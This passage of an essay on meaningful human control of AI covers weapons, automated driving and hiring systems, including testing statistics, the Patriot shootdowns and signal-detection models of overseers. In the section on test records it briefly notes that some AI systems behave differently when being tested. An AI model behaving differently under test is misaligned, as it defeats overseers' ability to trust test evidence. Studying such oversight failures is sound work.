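The two readings also differ about evil purposes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They consider the tracking condition satisfied because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. For them, a system can do terrible things while under meaningful human control. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the weapon seems to fail the condition, since the good reasons count against the attack.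 But the commander is obviously responsible, so this case poses some trouble for a theory that ties responsibility to control and accepts only good reasons.

### From conditions to designs and scores

Engineers can't easily turn either condition into a design. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore derived four properties to design for. One of their test cases is a hiring system that scores candidates on their facial expressions, words and tone of voice in recorded interviews. The employer sets a pass mark but receives no explanation of the scores.

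1. The system has an explicit domain of situations in which it ought to operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and stays inside it. Software may be able to score a face in cases where it should not.
2. The people and the software have appropriate and mutually compatible representations. There would be a mismatch if a recruiter took a score for "creativity" as a fact about character when the software had only found a correlation with earlier employees' appraisals.
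3. A person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. A recruiter who can only move the pass mark should not take all the blame for biased scores.
4. There are explicit links between what the software does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The requirement of ability and authority closes a gap in the tracing condition. Under the original wording, someone could satisfy the condition by understanding a system and accepting responsibility for it, even if they had no means of stopping it.

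Researchers have also tried to score tracing in automated driving. *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019) starts from the problem of preserving control over vehicles that drivers no longer fully operate. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes the scoring method, called a cascade model. The assessor first identifies the components of the driving system, including the driver, the vehicle and the traffic environment, then evaluates how far each person who might be involved can exert meaningful control. The resulting score measures how much control is present and can show where the tracing condition fails.

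This measures something different from the levels of driving automation, which run from 0, where the human does all the driving, to 5, where the system does. Those levels, like the labels for humans in and out of the loop, leave out what the person knows.

The scores can only be as good as the evidence about what people understand, which is hard to get. Simulator experiments in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) found that behavioural data could capture aspects of tracking in particular events, but that tracing could not be inferred from behaviour alone. A recording can show that a car gave way when its driver took the wheel, but not whether the driver knows the car's weaknesses or feels responsible for it. Researchers have to ask drivers, who may misjudge how much they understand.

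Tracking has its own measurement problem, because reasons may have no common unit. In Kozlovski's example, an officer deciding how to respond to a mutiny has to weigh justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. Several responses may be reasonable, and no calculation will show which is best. Kozlovski concludes that giving each reason a numerical place on the scale of near and distant reasons would mean inventing a unit that may not exist.

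The objection only partly succeeds, since Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the order of reasons rather than absolute values. But an order doesn't help when two reasons are equally distant. For a car behind a cyclist, one traffic norm may require leaving plenty of room while another forbids crossing the centre line. Suryana represents such human reasons in a machine-readable form and uses them to evaluate the paths a car could take. This lets people inspect how the reasons are weighed, though it can't prove that the weights are right.

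### Whose control, and whose responsibility?

Under the tracking condition, the reasons a system follows must be human, but they may belong to an operator, a programmer or a legislature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that the reasons must be relevant and that people must decide what is relevant for each use. This is their reply to the objection that the condition is too permissive because nearly every machine follows somebody's reasons. A self-driving car should follow traffic law and perhaps some unwritten customs of the road, but not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. They accept that two people may therefore endorse the condition but disagree about whether a given car meets it.

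In an army, the relevant reasons may belong to an organisation. *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) discusses a pilot who bombs a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. Others have already chosen the target, estimated the harm to civilians and recommended GPS-guided bombs. The pilot never sees the compound and releases the bomb when the onboard computer suggests it. Umbrello thinks the pilot's control is not meaningful, and that the debate should focus on how the armed forces as a whole control an attack.

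That may be the right place to look for tracking, but tracing still requires a human. An officer who approved the plan could meet this condition by knowing what the bombs can do and accepting responsibility for their effects. If each planner knew only their own part and considered the strike somebody else's decision, the organisation could follow its procedures perfectly and still not meet the condition.

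Veluwenkamp raises a deeper doubt about whether tracking can show who is responsible. Classical utilitarians think everyone has the same moral reason, which is to do whatever produces the most happiness. If they are right, a car's designer and its operator have the same moral reasons, so finding out which reasons the car followed would not show which of them was responsible for a crash.

He sees three possible responses. Supporters of the theory could reject utilitarianism and similar views, or they could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, and look for another foundation. The third, which he prefers, is to stop using the tracking condition to assign responsibility. It would then determine only whether a system follows good reasons, and the tracing condition alone would determine who is responsible. Whether anyone is responsible for a harm would therefore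 depend heavily on what the tracing condition requires a person to understand.

The understanding that tracing requires may support one kind of responsibility better than another. Kozlovski distinguishes being open to blame for an action from being able to explain or justify it. An officer who knows a drone's error rate, judges it acceptable and takes responsibility for the mission can fairly be open to blame for a mistaken strike, even if the officer has no idea why the drone chose that particular house.

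## Must an overseer follow a system's reasoning, or is it enough to foresee its behaviour?

Some writers would say that an officer who knows only a drone's error rate can still control the drone. Others would say that the officer doesn't control it and is only taking a risk that will probably turn out well. Liu and Xu are closer to the second view, because they think people can intervene effectively only if they understand how a system decides.

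Liu and Xu cite a 2024 analysis in which the philosopher Scott Robbins examines each word of the phrase "meaningful human control". A lot depends on what the person controls, as UNIDIR had noticed with weapons. It might be each output of a system, the data it learns from, or where people may use it. Someone who has to approve an output will want the reasons behind it, while someone who decides where a system may operate mainly needs to know what it will do there.

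### The case for requiring reasons

Philosophers commonly hold that responsibility requires knowledge as well as control. Under this knowledge condition, people are responsible for an action only if they knew what they were doing, or if their ignorance was their own fault. Aristotle already excused somebody who gives a friend a drink to save his life and kills him with it, but not somebody who is ignorant because he is drunk. Applied to AI, the condition gives an argument for requiring reasons:

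1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they knew, or should have known, what they were doing.
2. An overseer who approves an output without knowing the system's reasons for it does not know what they are doing.
3. So this overseer is not responsible for the harm.

The second premise is doubtful. A person normally has to know the circumstances and consequences of an act, and a man who pushes somebody off a bridge knows what he is doing even if he has never heard of gravity. Criminal law applies a similar standard, as Hua (2020) points out in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that "a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who sends a weapon into a market, aware that it will fire at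 anything warm, has that knowledge without understanding the software. Hua worries about the opposite case, in which the failure is unforeseeable and, as Crootof argued, a court can convict nobody. So the knowledge condition mostly supports foreseeability, as does the tracing condition's emphasis on capabilities and effects.

But the circumstances also include whether the man in a lorry is a fighter. If the commander's only evidence for that is a program's output, the commander knows that the program is usually right, which is not quite the same as knowing that this man is a fighter.

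An attack or a verdict needs grounds that apply to the particular case, and a system's general accuracy does not seem to provide them. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines that the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient. A nurse who asks why learns nothing useful from the reply that the surgeon is the best in the world.

A well-known example in the philosophy of law, from L. Jonathan Cohen, illustrates the problem. A thousand people watch a rodeo, and the organisers can show that only 499 of them paid. Any given spectator therefore probably didn't pay, and civil courts usually require only that a claim is probably true. Yet it seems wrong to order a randomly chosen spectator to pay, and it would still seem wrong if only ten people had bought tickets. The statistic applies equally to the spectators who did pay, just as a system's 99%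 accuracy applies equally to the one person in a hundred it gets wrong.

The comparison proves less than it seems to, because some instruments with a known error rate do give evidence about a particular case. A thermometer reading of 39°C is a good reason to think that a child has a fever, since the reading would have been lower if the child were well. The rodeo statistic would have been the same whichever spectator the organisers had picked. Software can work like the thermometer or like the statistic. Suppose two equally accurate programs label a man a fighter, one because it has detected a rifle and the other because nearly all the men in his district are fighters. To tell them apart, a commander has to know what each program responds to, but not how it computes its answer, and might learn this from well-chosen tests.

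*The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 ICRC blog post that does not state the organisation's own position, requires much more. It argues that people can keep moral agency over decisions made with AI only if they have a clear insight into the black box, including the data, its origin and the logic of the algorithms. The argument from justification doesn't support so strong a requirement, since a commander with independent evidence about a target hardly needs the machine's reasons.

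People also need reasons if they want to contest a decision. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, notes that somebody may accept all the facts behind a decision and still object to the argument built on them. Access to the data and accuracy figures does not help this person. One proposed solution is to let people suggest a different dividing line between approval and refusal, then test it against the system's own. Buijsman doubts this would work for an opaque system, because nobody knows exactly where its line is, so nobody can say why the alternative is better.

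This argument is strong for decisions about loans, jobs and benefits, but weak for missile strikes, because the target can't appeal. It also assumes that opaque systems can supply the reasons people want, which *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* doubts. That paper recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. One could equally conclude that if a system can't give people the reasons they have a right to, it shouldn't make the decision.

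### Soldiers, drugs and double standards

Those who think foreseeability is enough can point out that people have always relied on things they don't understand. Commanders cannot read their soldiers' minds, but they know how the soldiers trained and have behaved before, and the law holds commanders responsible on that basis. According to Hua, the legal scholar Peter Margulies first developed his standard for autonomous weapons by treating the weapon as the "subordinate" of a superior officer.

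The comparison leaves out most of what makes soldiers predictable. A sergeant ordered to clear a building knows, without being told, that the order does not include shooting the children inside. The commander can count on this because they would both understand the order the same way. Soldiers also fear punishment and are liable for their own crimes, in addition to the commander's liability. When a weapon takes the soldier's place, there is nobody below the commander to punish. A thousand drones running the same software may also all make the same mistake at about the same time, whereas a thousand soldiers will make different ones.

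Medicine is a better comparison. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. According to Buijsman, the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that preferring explainable systems to more accurate ones is unwarranted in fields where people understand so little about causes. The less accurate system misses more diseases, so patients' health suffers.

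Relying on an explanation can also do harm. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because their theory of the disease implied that this would stop it from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic surgery was equally effective. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer to protect them, but stopped early when more of them developed cancer than in the comparison group. A plausible explanation of how a weapon or a diagnostic program works is therefore not enough reason to trust it.

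Still, a drug is the same molecule in every patient, and patients' bodies are fairly alike. Regulators approve it for the conditions covered by its trials. When doctors use it outside those conditions, the trial results may not predict its effects. In the late 1950s doctors gave the sedative thalidomide to pregnant women, in whom nobody had properly tested it, and thousands of babies were born with severe malformations. A self-driving car leaves its tested conditions far more often than a drug does. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's software once mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. The comparison with drugs therefore supports using a black box whose conditions of use are about as narrow as a drug's.

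Some defenders of black boxes build part of this into their idea of reliability. Buijsman attributes to Durán and Jongsma the view that expert knowledge must support the use of a system, in addition to good test scores. A program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces might score well on a test set, but experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality. Somebody therefore has to understand what the program uses as evidence, even if nobody can follow its calculations.

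The philosophers Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan make the most general case against requiring explanations, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument roughly as follows:

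1. Opaque AI is no less transparent than human decision-makers are.
2. If that is so, it is a mistake to complain that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So the complaint is a mistake.

The first premise has some support from psychology. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide (reported in Young 2022, for the British Psychological Society). Peters (2024) similarly argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that when a scientist sorts specimens by eye, it can be rational to trust the result even though no colleague can guarantee that irrelevant features had no unconscious influence.

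Hill disputes the second premise, and Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations. The premise looks weak. People may tolerate opaque human minds only because they cannot inspect them. If engineers can easily make a program more transparent, the opacity of human minds is no reason not to do so.

The argument also overlooks how courts review judges' decisions. A judge must publish reasons that could justify the verdict, and a higher court checks whether they do, without trying to find out what went on in the judge's brain. The judge may have had other motives, but a judge who can find no respectable reason for a verdict will have trouble giving it. A single standard for people and machines could work the same way, requiring that somebody be able to offer reasons that survive criticism whenever a decision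 needs justifying. Zerilli and colleagues have a good case against demanding that a machine reveal its inner workings when no human can, but a much weaker one against demanding a justification.

### Should anyone delegate a decision that needs explaining?

Robbins thinks both sides start in the wrong place, because the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she can't say why she suddenly started dancing. Nobody concludes from the first case that children in general must be explicable. He concludes that people shouldn't use machine learning for any decision that requires an explanation.

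Robbins argues that explainable machine learning defeats its own purpose. An explanation helps an overseer only if the overseer already knows which considerations are acceptable. If a program refuses a loan because the applicant is short, the bank can overrule it, but only because the bank knows that height is irrelevant. And if the bank knows which considerations are relevant, he argues, it can write them into ordinary software with rules that anyone can read, so it doesn't need machine learning.

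This last step is too hasty. A chess player who is shown a good move may see at once why it is good, even if they would never have found it. A loan officer can likewise rule out height without being able to list everything that does matter, or to say how much a year in the same job should count against an unpaid phone bill. A learned model might supply those weights. Robbins allows that an explanation could reveal a new consideration, such as a link between eye colour and a disease, which researchers could then test and add to the rules. But that would be slow work for a model that combines hundreds of weak signals. His argument does establish that an explanation is useless to an overseer who has no standard for judging it, so a requirement to explain must be accompanied by overseers who are competent to judge the explanations.

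Robbins is more convincing about decisions that need no explanation. A program that classifies photographs of moles sends suspicious cases for a biopsy, and dermatologists can't fully put into words what they look for either. Another program listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Robbins reports that it was right 93% of the time, against 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. He says it cannot cause harm, because if it misses an arrest, the operator would have missed that arrest without it. A footnote in the same paper weakens this claim, since operators might come to assume that there is no arrest unless the program reports one, and then miss cases they would once have caught. Limiting the program's effects therefore also requires limiting how much people rely on it.

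### What a clean record can show

If foreseeing a system's behaviour is enough, an overseer needs good grounds for the forecast, and these usually come from tests. Suppose engineers run 3,000 trials of a drone that attacks military lorries, and it never attacks anything else. How low does that show the failure rate to be?

If the drone's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. A drone that failed more often than once in a thousand trials would therefore have had a more than 95% chance of failing at least once during the tests. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. Here that is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

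Even within this limit, an army that used the drone 10,000 times could expect up to ten wrongful attacks. To show that failures happen less than once in a million uses, engineers would need about three million trials without a failure. Repeating the same trial may add very little evidence. If the 3,000 trials consisted of ten scenarios run 300 times each, and the drone nearly always did the same thing in the same scenario, the engineers would have only about ten independent results, and the upper limit would be about 26%.

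Most importantly, the limit holds only for the mix of conditions in the tests, which might include 60 trials in fog out of 3,000 and none in snow.

| Where the army uses the drone | Relevant trials, all without failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| The same mixture of weather as in the tests | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Only in fog | 60 | 4.9% |
| Only in snow | 0 | None |

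The drone is the same in all three rows. An officer who moves it to a foggy coast can no longer rely on most of the evidence for its safety, although its official record still shows 3,000 trials and no failures. The same arithmetic applies to groups of people. Robbins notes that the mole classifier outperformed dermatologists overall but did badly on dark skin. Testers can find that kind of fault without an explanation of the program's decisions by counting errors separately for each group, but they have to think of the right groups.

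An enemy will look for conditions that the testers left out. Some AI systems also behave differently when someone is testing them, which makes test results weaker evidence of how they will behave in use, even if the conditions appear to match those of the test.

People who know how a system works can predict its behaviour in conditions where it has no record. Suppose the engineers know that the drone finds lorries by the heat of their engines. Without testing it in snow, they can predict that white ground will matter little, that the drone will miss a lorry that has been parked all night, and that it might attack a field kitchen. A structural engineer similarly calculates whether a new bridge will carry a load that no one has put on it.

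Knowing how a system reasons can also reveal that conditions have changed. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die more accurately than the alternatives, but rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Asthma patients had died less often in the hospital records it learned from because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had kept them alive. Testing the network on more of the same records wouldn't have exposed the danger, since the asthma patients in them had survived with that care. But a doctor told that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have noticed the problem.

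The network correctly predicted who dies under existing care, and the mistake would be to use its predictions for another purpose. But somebody has to notice that the purpose has changed, and it helps a great deal to know what the predictions depend on.

Mechanistic understanding extends a forecast only if it is correct and covers the parts that matter. It is still patchy for large neural networks. Buijsman notes that researchers can now isolate parts of a network that cause particular behaviour, but altering those parts doesn't always have the intended effect. For now, such knowledge may be most useful for choosing what to test. For example, an engineer who suspects that the drone relies on heat can check by putting a field kitchen, which also gives off heat, on the test range.

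### A weapon that keeps learning

A weapon that keeps learning after its release is the hardest case for foreseeability, yet Hua defends such weapons on grounds of foreseeability. A future weapon might process far more intelligence than any officer could and spare more civilians as a result. Requiring a human to approve each attack, as Roff and Moyes proposed, could then lead to more deaths. Margulies would keep a human override available at all times but would not require anyone to use it if the weapon performs at least as well as a human would. Hua thinks even the override could be harmful.

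In Hua's example, a weapon plans a strike that would kill ten civilians. A human supervisor overrides it and picks another target, which looks more lawful but leads to a worse result. (The printed text says that "less than ten" civilians die at the second target, but the argument only works if more do.) The duty to spare civilians would then count against letting the supervisor intervene.

Hua adopts the legal scholar Alan Schuller's test of whether a weapon's compliance with the law of war is reasonably predictable. If it is, no human has to intervene before the weapon fires. Hua describes this as a move from control as intervention to control as predictability, and adds that designers should make compliance as likely as feasible. They should also test the weapon with many different operators, because some people trust a machine too much and others override it whenever its choice looks odd.

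Hua also accepts that learning systems are unpredictable by definition, which seems to contradict the test but doesn't if people only have to predict the result. Anyone could foresee that AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself the board game Go, would beat a human, without being able to foresee its individual moves. Schuller likewise requires predictability only for behaviour that affects compliance with the law.

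This kind of forecast is much harder in war than in Go. The rules of Go don't change, every position is fully visible, and the score shows who has won. In war, a weapon's sensors may not show whether there are civilians in a cellar, and lawyers may disagree for years about whether a strike was proportionate. Learning also makes the test record go out of date. The more a weapon has changed after a month of fighting, the weaker the evidence from 3,000 clean trials in May, and somebody would have to look inside it or test it again to find out how much it has changed.

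The override example has a similar difficulty. Hua concedes that when a weapon's reasoning is opaque, a supervisor may be unable to spot a malfunction before the weapon strikes. A brilliant choice and a serious error can look the same from outside. The case for removing the override therefore depends entirely on the weapon's record, which is least informative in the unusual situations where the weapon's choices would surprise people most.

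Designers could avoid much of this by freezing the weapon's learning before the final tests. They could also rely on limits that learning cannot alter, such as the physical limits on a weapon's destructive power that Schuller mentions. A drone with fuel for one hour will not fly for two, whatever it has learned. Predicting this requires understanding how the drone works, but only a very simple part of it.

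### Which decisions need reasons, and which need only bounded effects

An overseer can be responsible for a system without following its reasoning, as defenders of foreseeability argue. Foreseeing its behaviour is enough when someone has established, through tests or physical limits, what the system will do in the conditions of use, and when no particular person is owed a justification. The interceptor at a military base is a fairly clear example. It fires in a known part of the sky, and because its targets are mortar rounds rather than people, no one is owed a justification for the decision to fire.

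An overseer needs reasons when a system's output is the main ground for doing something serious to a particular person, such as refusing a loan, imposing a prison sentence or attacking a man because of his pattern of phone calls. The reasons don't have to be the machine's own if a human can supply independent ones. An overseer also needs reasons when a system will face untested conditions and nothing else limits the damage. In that case the reasons help predict the system's behaviour, and some understanding of its mechanism may be more useful for this.

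One organisation may need both kinds of oversight for the same task. Buijsman describes a health insurer that uses a black-box program to score claims. The insurer pays those with high scores automatically and checks a sample to make sure the program is still accurate. An employee examines the rest without the program's help and approves many of them. Customers whose claims are approved have nothing to contest, so accuracy is enough for them. Every customer whose claim is refused can get reasons from the employee who refused it.

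Buijsman recommends this kind of arrangement for high-stakes decisions in general, rather than having a person check a machine's verdicts. One hospital program for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests hypotheses and further tests instead of declaring that a patient has the condition. The doctor then explains the diagnosis by the test results. Blackman reaches a similar conclusion in a review of the arguments on both sides in medicine, finding a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

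Buijsman grants that if an opaque system produces better results even after accounting for people's difficulty in relying on it and correcting it, its outcomes give no reason to object to it. The remaining objection is that people should be able to understand and challenge what others do to them, even if this makes decisions somewhat less accurate. How much accuracy to give up probably depends on the decision. A patient might forgo an explanation for a better chance of survival, while a defendant might not accept an unexplained conviction from a court that was right slightly more often.

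Military targets fall at various points between the interceptor and the phone calls. A tank in a desert is a target because of what it is, and a photograph shows most of what a commander needs to justify the attack. A weapon that searches for tanks there could meet the standard with good tests and firm limits. When a weapon searches for individual fighters in a town, a photograph may show only a man with a bag, and the commander who approves the strike needs to know what makes the man a target.

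## Is the power to stop a system enough without understanding it?

The AI Act requires that overseers be able to overrule a system's outputs and switch it off. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer needs this power and three other things. Someone with the power to intervene may seem to be in control even if they understand little about the system.

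Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. To do this reliably, an overseer needs what they call causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a danger and choose a remedy. The other two requirements are self-control, which means being able to decide on an action and carry it out, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly.

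Each condition can fail while the others hold. An overseer with a broken stop button lacks causal power, and so does one whose employer ignores their decisions by default. Supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so dull that no normal person can stay attentive, which is a failure of self-control. A racist who overrules a university admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly has power, knowledge and self-control, but makes the outcome worse.

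Epistemic access is the requirement that involves understanding. The overseer has to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how to influence the system and what effect each intervention would have. Most of this is foreseeability, functional understanding and knowledge of the surroundings. Sterz and colleagues say that explanations of a system's outputs can improve epistemic access but don't require them, and they allow an overseer to be ignorant of anything that doesn't affect the task.

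Sometimes very little knowledge is enough. In one example, a person sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and presses the stop button. The danger is visible, and stopping the robot presumably hurts nobody, so the power to stop it is nearly all this person needs. That power is much less useful when a faulty output looks just like a sound one, or when stopping the system is itself dangerous.

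### Two Patriot missiles

Both difficulties arose in the Iraq War. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait while the crew of an American Patriot battery watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on the crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight towards them. The battery queried the object electronically and got no friendly reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

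The Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry. They could also have prevented the deaths. A Patriot's operators can withhold authorisation in semi-automatic mode, halt a launch in automatic mode and abort a missile in flight (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). Even a short delay might have been enough, because the inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

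What the crew lacked was a reason to wait. They could have had one if they had known any of the following:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad. Programmers had based them on the many types that exist worldwide, not on the threat from Iraq, and a descending jet could meet them.
- The missing reply was weak evidence. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its own crew didn't know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of reply that all coalition aircraft used.
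- The object was in a place where a friendly aircraft might well be. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

Knowing about the criteria and the transponders would have been functional understanding, and knowing about the traffic would have been knowledge of the surroundings.

Some of this knowledge existed elsewhere. The Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at its research laboratory, and his colleagues to find out how the situation had arisen. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the information never reached crew training or procedures. Crews learned instead to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. According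 to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other air traffic had atrophied.

The second shootdown followed an attempt to give people more control. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but in automatic mode the first launcher to become ready would fire at once. One did. Its missile looked for a ballistic missile that didn't exist, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it,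 killing the pilot. (In his 2007 report, Hawley had written that the system misclassified the F-18 itself.)

The tactical director had full authority over the launchers, but either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure what "ready" would do in that mode. Knowing the mode and what the command does in it is about the simplest functional understanding an operator can have.

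Hawley concludes that an automated system in the hands of a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". American rules had long required "positive human control" over such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined it, and in practice a "warm body" at the control station could satisfy it. Hawley thinks operators often need deep knowledge, including how the control algorithms determine the system's behavior. In the two shootdowns, though, knowing a few rules about the Patriot's modes and criteria would have helped a lot. The hard part was remembering them during what one general called a minute of panic after almost 24 hours of boredom.

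### Who takes the blame

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted. In his view, the board was judging with hindsight, and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator often takes the blame for accidents with automated systems. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

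One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room directly showed the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but they had acted on false information from the control room's instruments. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

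Three Mile Island also shows that the power to override a system can make things worse. Someone who doesn't understand what state the system is in can switch off a part that is working. A local journalist said years later that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened.

In 2009, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 had almost complete control of their aircraft when it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and one of the pilots had raised the nose until the wings lost lift. Lowering the nose would have corrected this. But the angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The pilots needed to know that silence could mean a deeper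 stall to interpret this correctly. Elish accepts that they should have been able to recover, but points out that years of monitoring automated flight had left the two junior pilots with little practice at it.

Elish does not claim that every accident ends with a scapegoat. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Blame seems more likely to fall on an operator when an accident is sudden and public and the operator appears to have had a chance to prevent it, as an operator with a stop button does.

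A stop button may not be enough to secure accountability. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On that view, an operator who has a button but doesn't know when to press it is not responsible for failing to press it, though they may be responsible for neglecting their training. The employer can blame the operator but hasn't made anyone responsible for the outcome. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this an illusion of human control in *Keeping an Eye on AI*.

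Operators may notice when they have no meaningful choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted commanders to feel responsible for what their weapons do. Naming someone as the overseer probably won't make them feel responsible if they can see that their decisions hardly matter.

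### What a veto is worth

One can estimate how much understanding adds to a veto. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Whether an overseer catches errors depends on both sensitivity, which is how well they can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and response bias, which is how readily they report an error on given evidence.

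Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty. An overseer who catches 60% of the faulty outputs and wrongly stops 5% of the sound ones will stop 12 faulty outputs and 49 sound ones. An overseer who can't tell the two kinds apart and stops 5% of all outputs will stop one faulty output and 49 sound ones. Both have the same veto and use it at a similar rate, but the overseer who can recognise faults catches 12 times as many.

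Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the two rates after converting each to a position on the normal curve:

d′ = z(share of faulty outputs stopped) − z(share of sound outputs stopped)

Here z gives the number of standard deviations from the mean. For the overseer who recognises faults, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. For the overseer who can't, both rates are 5%, so d′ is zero.

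An overseer can catch more faults by becoming more suspicious, without learning anything, but will then also stop more sound outputs. The table shows this tradeoff with sensitivity fixed at 1.9.

| Overseer | Faulty outputs stopped, of 20 | Sound outputs stopped, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises faults (d′ = 1.9), trusting | 7 | 10 |
| Recognises faults (d′ = 1.9), moderate | 12 | 49 |
| Recognises faults (d′ = 1.9), suspicious | 17 | 196 |
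| Cannot tell them apart (d′ = 0), stops 5% | 1 | 49 |
| Cannot tell them apart (d′ = 0), stops 60% | 12 | 588 |

Accuracy alone is a misleading measure of these overseers. Someone who never stops anything is right 980 times in 1,000, while the moderate overseer is right only 943 times. But the moderate overseer is worth having if letting a fault through does more than about four times as much harm as stopping a sound output. For the overseer who stops 5% of outputs at random to be worth having, a fault would have to do 49 times as much harm.

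The Patriot crews faced a far more lopsided mix of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had misclassified only one sortie in 20,000 as a missile, it would have produced about two false alarms. American units carried out 11 Patriot engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft.

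The Army's instruction to trust the system made crews more reluctant to stop a launch, and their ignorance of its weaknesses made them less able to tell correct classifications from wrong ones. Telling them to be more suspicious would have corrected only the first problem, and would have made them hesitate over real missiles. After the war, the Army addressed both problems by accepting that the system is sometimes wrong and beginning to teach crews how to query it to confirm or reject a classification. Hawley reports that crews in later tests still made similar mistakes when events departed from the script.

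The model also applies to unfair outputs, but Langer and colleagues point out that nobody can count these errors without first choosing a standard of fairness. Two reviewers who understand a hiring system equally well may stop different outputs because they disagree about what is fair to applicants, and technical knowledge can't settle that disagreement.

### Do explanations help overseers catch errors?

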